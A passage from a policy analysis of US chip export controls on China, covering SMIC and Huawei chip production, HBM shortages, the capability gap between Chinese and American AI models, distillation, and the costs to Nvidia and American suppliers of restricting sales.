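SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, probably explains why Huawei replaced the 910C with the slower 950. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of the dies for a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone processor worked, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would work at the same density of defects. By the same arithmetic, about 18 percent of the 910C's 665-square-millimeter dies would work, and about 35 percent of the 950's, which measure roughly 400. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so the 70 percent is an assumption, but smaller dies would have a higher yield whatever the exact figure.

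SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. Slow production ties up money and means engineers take longer to learn from mistakes.

There is less evidence on cost. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT will sell for around $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the Huawei chip would provide less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar as the B300, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Neither price shows how much SMIC spends to make a working die, and a government that wants domestic chips can cover any loss.

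The performance gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips will grow if both companies follow their published plans. Nvidia's B300 is already about seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, but the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would still only come close to the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024.

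### Memory now, lithography later

For now, the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's chip production more than SMIC's manufacturing capacity does. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that Huawei could produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every die its foundries could make.

Recent reports suggest that the shortage persists. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, although Huawei was shipping its own memory without saying who made it. Stan (2026) reports in *HBM smuggling* that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM for its next chip, the 960DT. Huawei probably wouldn't ask this of customers if its supply were secure.

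SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to devote 100,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. On that basis, Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 from Chinese HBM alone, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If smugglers brought in ten times as much HBM as Huawei got at home, which Epoch AI considers implausible, the share would rise to 11 percent.

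Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei in 2026, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. The HBM controls are therefore the main constraint on China's chip production now, and the lithography controls will matter more later.

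### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

All this shows that China is short of good chips, but it could still be making more of them than it would have without the controls. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the main effect of the controls has been to speed up the switch to Chinese suppliers. Testing that claim would require comparing China's industry with the one it would have built without the controls.

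China was already trying to make more of its own chips before the 2022 controls. In 2015, a year after its big subsidies began, it aimed to make 70 percent of the chips it used by 2025, but it reached only about 30 percent. The subsidies would have produced some of the growth after 2022 even without the controls. The United States had also restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and stopped foundries from supplying it in 2020, so comparing the years before and after 2022 understates whatever effect the controls had on Huawei.

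The controls may also have increased demand for Chinese chipmaking tools. Chinese chipmakers used to prefer foreign tools because they were better, and Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15 percent of the domestic market before the controls tightened. Their share rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, according to CSIS. This is the best evidence that the controls helped Chinese suppliers. China's tool imports reached a record in 2025, so the share didn't rise just because foreign tools had disappeared. But the gains are probably concentrated in tools for older kinds of chips, as CSIS says.

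The market share of Chinese AI chips is much weaker evidence. TrendForce, a market research firm, projects that it will reach 50 percent in 2026. But if China used to buy 80 foreign chips and 20 domestic ones each month, and the controls cut the foreign ones to 20, the domestic share would rise from 20 to 50 percent with no increase in Chinese production. Beijing's own limits on buying Nvidia chips raise the share in the same way. They also guarantee Huawei customers, so the US controls aren't the only cause of that demand.

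Finally, a fair comparison has to include what China lost because of the controls. Supporters can point to the 5 million 910Cs that Huawei might have made with enough HBM. That figure is too high as an estimate of what Huawei would have made without any controls, because Nvidia could then sell freely in China too. Many of Huawei's customers would buy Nvidia chips instead, and Huawei might not want to make 5 million of its own.

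CSIS goes further, saying that the controls are producing real innovation. Its examples include an optical chip from a Shanghai university, targets set by Zhejiang Province and a prototype EUV machine that former ASML engineers reportedly built in Shenzhen with parts from old ASML machines. None of these has yet added to the supply of AI chips. CSIS also mentions that China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls", but the general controls came in October, too late to explain most of the year's decline.

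Huawei's plan to get around SMIC's limits is a better example of innovation. The company wants to stack layers of circuits, using bonding tools that the export controls mostly don't cover. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such tools, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter, according to Epoch AI. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an AI chip until 2030. In this case, the controls seem to have redirected Chinese engineering and delayed it by several years.

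The controls have probably sped up China's replacement of foreign suppliers, especially of tools for older chips, while reducing the number and quality of AI chips it can make. The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because one measures the share that China makes itself and the other how much it makes.

### The Mate 60 Pro

The same disagreement came up in August 2023, when Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone while Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, was visiting China. TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart, found that SMIC had made the phone's processor with a 7-nanometer-class process. Critics of the controls said China had overcome them in less than a year. Supporters answered that Huawei's phones had used a better TSMC processor in 2020, and Raimondo told Congress she had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale.

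The phone was a poor test of either claim. TechInsights had already found a 7-nanometer-class SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, so the general controls of that October can't have prompted SMIC to develop the process, although the earlier restrictions on Huawei may have. The phone also wasn't evidence that the allied controls had failed, because the Dutch licensing rule for DUV machines took effect three days after it went on sale. A phone processor is also much easier to produce than an AI chip because it is smaller.

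Later developments are more informative. SMIC's best process in 2026 is still in the 5-to-7-nanometer class, as supporters of the controls would have predicted. But Huawei's production of AI chips has roughly tripled since 2024, more than Raimondo's remark would have suggested, even allowing for the TSMC dies.

### What would decide the matter by 2028

Both sides have made forecasts that run to 2028, so several can be checked fairly soon. The thresholds in the right-hand column are a matter of judgment.

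| Observation | Consistent with the controls holding | Evidence that they are failing |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2028 using Chinese HBM | About 1 million H100-equivalents | 5 million or more |
| The Ascend 970 | Late, scarce or well short of four times the 950's speed | On time, at full speed and in large numbers |
| Chinese EUV lithography | Still a prototype | Chips for sale that a Chinese EUV machine printed |
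| SMIC's advanced capacity, if the allies match the American tool controls | Growth stalls as stocks of foreign tools run out | Growth continues with Chinese tools |

An early sign will come in February 2027, when Huawei is due to present its own HBM design at a conference in San Francisco. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the design has twice as many data connections as the current standard. A conference paper can show that the memory works, but not that anyone can make millions of stacks of it.

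The most useful evidence on whether the controls caused China's progress would be what Chinese factories buy when they have a choice, since output alone can't show the cause. American companies can still sell them many tools for making older chips. If Chinese factories keep replacing those tools with domestic ones of similar or worse quality, fear of future controls is a likely reason. If they switch only where the Chinese tools are better or cheaper, the subsidies that began in 2014 may explain most of the progress.

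## Whether less computing power means weaker AI

By every published estimate, Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. Yet in mid-2026 the best Chinese models were only about half a year behind. Either chips matter less than supporters of the controls think, or Chinese companies have been making up for the shortage in other ways.

### From chips to ability

A developer with more chips can train a larger model on more text. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that each tenfold increase in training computation lowered a model's prediction error by about 11 percent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, explains that such "scaling laws" let developers estimate how much a model will improve before they pay for the full training run. These gains can matter more than the percentage suggests, because models master the easy predictions early and later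 improve on hard ones, such as the next step of a proof.

Chips also matter after training. Models usually answer hard questions better if they first write out their reasoning, which can take thousands of extra tokens. An agent that works on a program for hours may produce millions. Since the first of these reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores on Epoch AI's capability index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that step. Longer answers probably explain only part of the difference, because developers also train reasoning models differently. The model repeats the extra computation for every question, so a company with few chips may have a good model but be unable to offer it widely.

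Better methods improve algorithmic efficiency, meaning they reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several measurements of this. One, based on 231 language models, found that the computation needed for fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Another, based on the price of running open models, gives a factor of 3.2 a year after allowing for better hardware, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.8.

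Efficiency gains also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a decade of progress may have made very small training runs only 20 times more efficient, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for language models generally. This is weak evidence that Chinese developers gain little from efficiency improvements, because the small runs used 10¹⁶ operations and DeepSeek-V3 used more than 300 million times as many.

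These figures allow a rough prediction of how far behind a shortage of chips should leave China. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If methods also become 2.7 times as efficient each year, the frontier advances as if computation were growing 13.5-fold a year. A Chinese developer with the same methods as an American developer at the frontier, but a tenth of the chips, would then be about 11 months behind, because that is how long the frontier takes to advance tenfold. With the report's full range for efficiency gains, a factor of 2 to 6 a year, the lag is between 8 and 12 months.

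A severe shortage should therefore produce a lag of several months while the frontier is moving this fast. Critics who cite a short lag as proof that the controls have failed expect too much of them, as do supporters who think a tenfold advantage in chips will keep China years behind.

### How far behind Chinese models are

No single test measures a model's ability, and developers don't run every model on the same tests. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index, using a method like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so a model gets more credit for doing well on a test that most others fail. Epoch AI reports that, on this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

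This average is the most cited figure, but its data start after the first general chip rule, so there is no earlier gap to compare it with.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked only about two months behind. Much of the difference came from tests that a developer can't easily prepare for. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, they scored 44 and 78.

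CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, which has used CAISI's work for publicity. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions, so its figures deserve more trust than the press statements about them.

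Results from the summer of 2026 showed a smaller gap between Chinese and American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and that it matched an Anthropic model from February in cyberattack skills.

Then on July 16 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat the best American models on the market in front-end coding tests. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) is the strongest interpretation of that result. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

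In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) shows that K3's measured lag behind the US frontier depends heavily on the index used. K3 was less than two months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, 58 percent of which consists of agent tasks and short coding problems. It was four to five months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, which gives hard tests more credit. It also did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model in advanced mathematics. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* notes that K3's preliminary Epoch score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

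| Chinese model | Measurement | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best models since 2023 | Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, including private tests | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, by release dates of equal models | 6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, preliminary Epoch AI index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

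All of these figures measure how long ago an American model first reached the same level. They depend on public release dates, and American companies sometimes hold models back. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Based on the overall trend, scaling01 also estimated that Chinese developers would need 11 months, until March 2027, to match Mythos Preview.

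By autumn the American companies had released stronger models. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index. K3 had ranked third on that index in July, so the summer's catch-up was probably due in part to K3 coming out between American releases.

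Months are a better measure than percentages of how far one AI model trails another, because a small percentage gap can represent months of progress. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) based its headline on a 2.7 percent gap in Stanford's AI Index. A similarly small gap on Epoch AI's scale, where Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 3.3 percent below GPT-5, equals about four months of progress at the frontier.

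### What DeepSeek proved

DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. In its technical report, DeepSeek said that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, which many people took to be the cost of creating the model.

That figure covered only the final training run. The report said that it excluded earlier research and experiments, and because it was based on the price of renting chips, it also excluded salaries. DeepSeek ran the training on 2,048 chips for about two months, but SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company had access to some 50,000 chips of the same generation. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, again for the training alone.

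Critics of the controls pointed out that a Chinese company had come close to OpenAI's best model using a weakened chip, the H800. Supporters answered that the H800 was legal only because of a badly written rule, and that the company's V3 model was cheap mainly because all AI was getting cheaper.

Epoch AI's data partly support the critics. V3 used about an eighth of Epoch's estimate of the computation used for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the March 2025 version of V3 scored higher than Sonnet had nine months earlier. Ordinary efficiency gains over nine months would explain using about half as much computation, or a quarter at the top of the usual range. The Sonnet estimate is speculative, but a comparison with xAI's Grok 3 gives a similar result. Grok 3 used about 100 times as much computation as V3 and scored only two points higher, a difference within the margin of error.

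Comparisons of this kind leave out computation done by other developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates how much performance each developer gets from its training computation. It estimates that DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers and that Microsoft is 60.5 times as efficient. Microsoft is known for small models trained partly on text generated by OpenAI's larger models, so its figure probably includes some of OpenAI's computation. A Chinese developer that trains on American models' answers would also look more efficient than it is.

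V4 Pro is a better test of the later controls because it came out two and a half years after BIS restricted the H800. It was about eight months behind, whereas R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. The longer gap is consistent with a chip shortage that was starting to slow DeepSeek down, but both gaps are within the range Epoch AI has seen since 2023.

### Money, talent and data

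American companies raised $285.9 billion in private investment, according to an AI Index figure reported by Caixin Global, and a company with less money would have fewer chips even without export controls. Prices could help show whether Chinese companies have fewer chips because of the controls or because they have less money. If they were only short of money, they would buy fewer chips at the normal price. If the controls are what limits them, they should be paying more than American companies do to buy or rent the same chip.

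Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, had only $105 million in revenue in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion at its stock market debut in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. If it can now raise billions and its models still arrive late, lack of money is a poor explanation for the delay.

A shortage of talent looks less likely. In the summer of 2025, Alibaba and OpenAI released open models within two weeks of each other, trained with almost the same amount of computation. Alibaba's scored 145 on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's scored 140. The comparison somewhat favors Alibaba because the OpenAI model was not the company's best, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese engineers are the weak point.

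American companies may also have better data, because they see which solutions work for the millions of people who use their coding agents. If that were the main cause of the gap, Chinese models should be furthest behind in everyday coding. But K3 scored best in coding and worse in mathematics and cyberattack.

### Training on American models' answers

In a technique called distillation, a company sends questions to another developer's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. When DeepSeek published R1, it showed that only about 800,000 samples were enough to make much smaller models reason far better. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The alleged total is about 20 times the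 number of samples DeepSeek used, though it covers three companies.

Distillation narrows the gap that a chip shortage opens, which makes the shortage's effect harder to see. It could explain why China has been about seven months behind, rather than the 8 to 12 months in the rough calculation above, but so could published research and skilled engineering.

A model's uneven results across skills might show how much it was trained on other models' answers, a method called distillation. American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on their models' answers should be weak at cyberattacks. K3 fits this pattern, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. But CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier in cyberattack skills than overall.

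A better test began in the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic became more effective at blocking distillation. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because of these safeguards, according to an anonymous source in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). The remote-access rule took effect only on November 19, so it can't explain much of that delay, although the source said the rule could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot has reportedly responded to the safeguards by distilling Google's and Meta's models instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

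### Where a shortage would show first

A company short of chips can protect its flagship model for a while by running fewer experiments. Outsiders won't see the canceled experiments, but they may notice longer gaps between major models. According to The Business Times' sources, Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all the computing power it rents abroad.

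Prices are a less reliable sign of a shortage. A shortage of computing power should make Chinese services expensive, yet K3 cost 40 percent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. But a company may accept a loss to win customers, and a low price is weak evidence of ample computing power if customers can't get the service. Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu AI, rationed its coding plan in early 2026, which is more direct evidence of a shortage than any price.

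In *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, Miller (2025) proposes judging the controls partly by China's share of the AI infrastructure market. That is a better measure than how widely people use Chinese models, because companies abroad can run the published models on their own chips. A chip shortage should therefore hold back Chinese cloud services abroad well before it holds back downloads of Chinese models.

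### What an army needs

Many military uses of AI need very little computing power. A model that finds vehicles in drone footage might take 10²⁰ operations to train. At the speed assumed earlier, one H100 would finish in about three days. Training the language model with 70 billion weights would take about 60,000 times as much computation. Once trained, the vehicle-finding model can run on a small chip inside the drone. No plausible limit on China's total supply of computing power would prevent it from training and using such models.

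An army could also use the large models that Chinese companies publish. At one byte per weight, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. About 30 H20 chips could hold them, with a few more needed for working memory. China lawfully imported well over a million H20s. The controls can affect how good such a model is and how many copies the army can run at once. The number of copies would matter for listening to millions of phone calls but much less for planning a single operation.

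Cyberattacks are different because a better model can do things that a weaker one can't. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best American models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 cases on average, while K3 never did. K3 completed an attack on a small simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models. A lead of a few months could matter a good deal here, at least until the next Chinese model is released.

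### What would settle it

The November 2026 rule is the best test so far of whether less computing power means weaker AI, because it hurts some Chinese companies more than others. Moonshot relies on chips it rents abroad, while Alibaba also designs its own. If computing power is the main constraint, Moonshot should fall behind Alibaba over the next year, even though American companies are trying to stop both from distilling American models. If distillation matters more, the companies that relied on it most should fall behind, whatever chips they have. Researchers would need to know how much computation each new model used, which Chinese companies don't always disclose. They would also need private tests of the models, because companies can prepare for public ones.

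If China's computing power fell from a tenth of the American level to a thirtieth, the calculation used earlier would predict that Chinese models would lag American ones by about 16 months. If they still stayed only seven months behind on private tests, even without American models to learn from, the link between chips and ability would be much weaker than the case for strict controls requires.

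## What the United States gains and loses by selling chips to China

Since January 2026, sales of Nvidia's H200 have tested some of the commercial arguments for selling chips to China. BIS approved exports of hundreds of thousands of H200s and similar AMD chips, but by November Chinese companies had received perhaps a tenth of that number. Beijing caused much of the shortfall, a possibility that advocates of sales had mostly not planned for.

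### Approved, delivered and paid for

On November 19, Representative Brian Mast published license records that BIS normally keeps confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact figure. Mast sponsors the bill that would let Congress block such sales, so he had a reason to publicize a large number, but the number comes from BIS's tables.

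The tables are dated May 11, 2026, so their label "Approved, not shipped" describes the position on that date, six months before anyone outside the government saw them. EconoTimes lists the main buyers. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could sell another 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The committee stresses that Alibaba and Tencent are on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, but Inquisitr notes that some buyers were added to that list only after BIS had approved their licenses.

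Deliveries were much smaller. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "very few shipments" and called the quantity "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). By November several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne.

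Nvidia's revenue gives a rough check on that report. Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended October 25. If each cost $30,000 to $40,000, that would be 60,000 to 80,000 chips, enough for six to eight companies to get 10,000 each. Kress also said Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China, but she didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

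| Stage | Amount | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that sellers asked to export | 3.4 million | Released November 2026 |
| Chips that BIS approved | 879,868 | May 2026 |
| Chips delivered | "Very few" | July 2026 |
| Chips delivered | About 10,000 each to several companies | November 2026 |
| Nvidia's revenue from licensed chips | $2.4 billion | Quarter to October 25, 2026 |

Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland, but this figure doesn't fit with the others. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times what Nvidia reported selling to China that quarter. They can't have been there for long, because Kessler's statement in July covered Hong Kong. At least 225,000 of the chips that BIS had approved by May were AMD's, so 600,000 would be nearly every Nvidia chip it had approved by then.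 Nvidia may still have owned most of the chips, or BIS may have approved more after May, but the figure needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

### What Beijing allowed

The Chinese government had already discouraged purchases of the H20. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to license the chip, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in it. A few of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licenses by August, but the company had recorded no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended in July, according to Fortune (2025). Worldwide H20 sales were only about $50 million in the following quarter. VectorShift, summarizing Nvidia's call with investors, says that large orders never came because of geopolitics and stronger competition in China. That November, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips.

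Beijing was somewhat more flexible about the H200. Chinese officials began to approve imports case by case, and the first chips arrived in the summer of 2026. But according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

That requirement makes sense if Beijing's main concern is the market for Chinese chips. If ByteDance runs a data center in Shanghai on H200s, Huawei can't supply it, but Huawei was less likely to win the order for a data center abroad. ByteDance still gets much of the benefit by using the chips remotely. However, chips kept abroad are more exposed to American pressure, and moving them to a third country could require a new or amended license from BIS.

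China's response to the H200 also weakens McGuire's view that China refused the H20 as a tactic to get better chips. The United States then offered the H200, which is much faster, and China still kept most of the supply out. China may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but it now seems more likely that it was protecting Huawei's market.

### How dependent Chinese companies are

Chinese companies want American chips. Nvidia and AMD would hardly have applied to sell 3.4 million of them without serious interest from buyers. The applications may overstate demand, though, because a seller that expects BIS to cut its request has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

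The quantities Beijing let in suggest which uses it considers hardest to handle with Chinese hardware. Ten thousand H200s are enough for a substantial training run but far too few to serve hundreds of millions of users. This fits Tencent's statement that domestic chips can handle inference while training is the bottleneck. Beijing hasn't published its criteria, so this interpretation rests only on reported numbers.

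These sales were also too small to test whether Nvidia's software keeps Chinese developers loyal. The 60,000 to 80,000 chips have computing power equal to about 7 to 9 percent of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Chinese developers were already using Nvidia's software on many more chips that they had bought earlier, rented or obtained from smugglers, so the licensed sales did little to strengthen their attachment to it. Beijing also showed that it could override developers' preference for Nvidia.

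The small number of chips sold limited both the revenue and the security risk. The 25 percent tariff on those sales would have brought the government at most about $600 million. If all 879,868 approved chips had reached China, they would have provided at least as much computing power as Huawei's entire estimated output for the year, and the United States would have received much more money and taken a much larger risk.

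### What the restrictions cost Nvidia

The clearest loss came from the sudden H20 restriction in April 2025. In May Nvidia reported a charge of $4.5 billion, less than the $5.5 billion it had first expected, because it could reuse some of the materials. It also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter, equal to about 17 percent of its total revenue in that period.

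Nvidia sold some of that inventory outside China. It reported about $650 million in such H20 sales in the quarter to July 2025, which let it reverse $180 million of the earlier charge (Nvidia, 2025). Most of the loss came from building a large stock of chips for China just before the rules changed. A year's notice would have reduced Nvidia's loss, but it would also have given Chinese companies a year to stockpile.

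China's share of Nvidia's revenue had been falling for years before that, as the company's annual reports show.

| Fiscal year, ending in January | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | $26.9 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | $27.0 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | $130.5 billion | 13% |

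China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved, but revenue from China more than doubled. Most of the decline in share reflects Nvidia's growth elsewhere, so citing only the percentages makes the controls look more costly than they were. The figures also include gaming chips and other products. In the quarter ending in July 2025, when Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers, China still provided about 6 percent of its revenue. The figures are based on the customer's billing address, so they miss Chinese companies that buy through other places, such as Singapore.

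By late 2026, licensed AI chips for China were a small business for Nvidia. They brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October, about 2 percent of the company's total revenue of $115.8 billion. In August, Nvidia had forecast total revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2 percent, assuming no revenue from these chips in China. Without the $2.4 billion, it would still have beaten the top of that range by more than $3 billion. Its forecast for the next quarter again assumes no such revenue, though that assumption was wrong for the October quarter.

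### Whether lost sales reduced research

Nvidia's research spending kept rising while its Chinese business shrank. The company spent $7.05 billion on research and development in the quarter to July 2026, up 64 percent from a year earlier (Nvidia, 2026). It might have spent even more on research with Chinese revenue. But in the first half of its fiscal year, it spent $39 billion on buying back its own shares and $13.4 billion on research, so it could pay for another promising project without selling chips in China.

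Nvidia spends about 7.3 percent of its revenue on research. As a rough estimate, $2.4 billion in sales to China would therefore pay for about $175 million of research, or 2.5 percent of what the company spent on research in the July quarter. Huang estimated in 2025 that an open Chinese market could be worth about $50 billion a year, which at the same rate would pay for almost $3.7 billion of research, or about 13 percent of Nvidia's current research spending. The argument that Chinese sales fund research is therefore weak for the sales that have happened and stronger for an open market, which neither government has adopted as policy.

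Even the larger figure assumes Nvidia could make the extra chips. In late 2025, cloud companies had rented out all their Nvidia chips, according to VectorShift, and Nvidia cited shortages of electricity, financing, memory and foundry capacity. Demand has continued to grow. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) says that the five largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, and that Amazon's cloud business was adding 2 million Nvidia chips. While demand exceeds supply, a chip sold to Alibaba is usually one that another customer doesn't get, so the sale adds little to Nvidia's total revenue.

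The January licensing rule further weakens the commercial case, because exports to China must not reduce the supply available to American customers. Sales to China can therefore bring in new money only if factories have spare capacity. That capacity may grow over time. The H200 and Blackwell chips use closely related TSMC processes, but Nvidia's new Rubin chips use a more advanced one, which could free some of the older production lines. Nvidia is also paying for expansion. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Over several years, guaranteed demand from China could persuade suppliers to build more factories, so the Chinese market could eventually matter despite today's shortage.

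### The New York Fed study of American suppliers

Unlike Nvidia, most American exporters don't have customers waiting for everything they can make. The best evidence on a broader group of companies comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report revised in 2025.

The researchers identified every Chinese organization that BIS had added to at least one of three lists: the Entity List, a military user list, and the Unverified List, which covers buyers whose legitimacy BIS couldn't confirm. There were 732, made up of 497 corporations and 235 universities and other institutions. The researchers then used a commercial database of suppliers and customers to find American companies that had been selling to these organizations. They compared each supplier with unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry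 at the same time, so an industry-wide slump shouldn't distort the result.

American suppliers complied, and many also dropped Chinese customers that weren't on any list, though the law didn't require it. The researchers think suppliers feared that those customers would pass the goods on. Over the next three years, the suppliers didn't replace the customers they lost with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

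Suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent more than expected when BIS listed a customer. This cost the average supplier $857 million in market value and suppliers as a group $130 billion. These figures imply that the average supplier was worth about $34 billion, so a few very large companies probably account for much of the total loss. Suppliers' revenue, profits and employment also fell relative to those of similar companies, and banks tightened their lending terms. Capital spending didn't fall significantly, which Crosignani and colleagues interpret as a sign that the suppliers' long-term investment opportunities hadn't changed much.

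One of the commercial arguments is that a control other countries don't match can move sales from American companies to their competitors, and the study supports it quite well. Listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from foreign suppliers that the American controls didn't cover. ASML, for example, sold them more lithography machines until the Dutch government restricted its exports.

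There are several reasons not to apply the $130 billion to the chip rules. The study measures the effect of listing particular customers, while the chip rules restrict products by performance for a whole country. Its data end around the start of the AI boom. Suppliers in the study couldn't replace lost customers, whereas Nvidia had cloud companies competing for its chips. A fall in market value reflects what investors expect, not the amount of cash lost. It also doesn't measure the loss to the country, because some of the business may go to other American companies. If those companies are in the comparison group, the study will overstate the harm. Finally, the results are averages over many industries, and a small maker of chipmaking tools that loses its largest Chinese customer could do much worse.

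### Three million chips that didn't arrive

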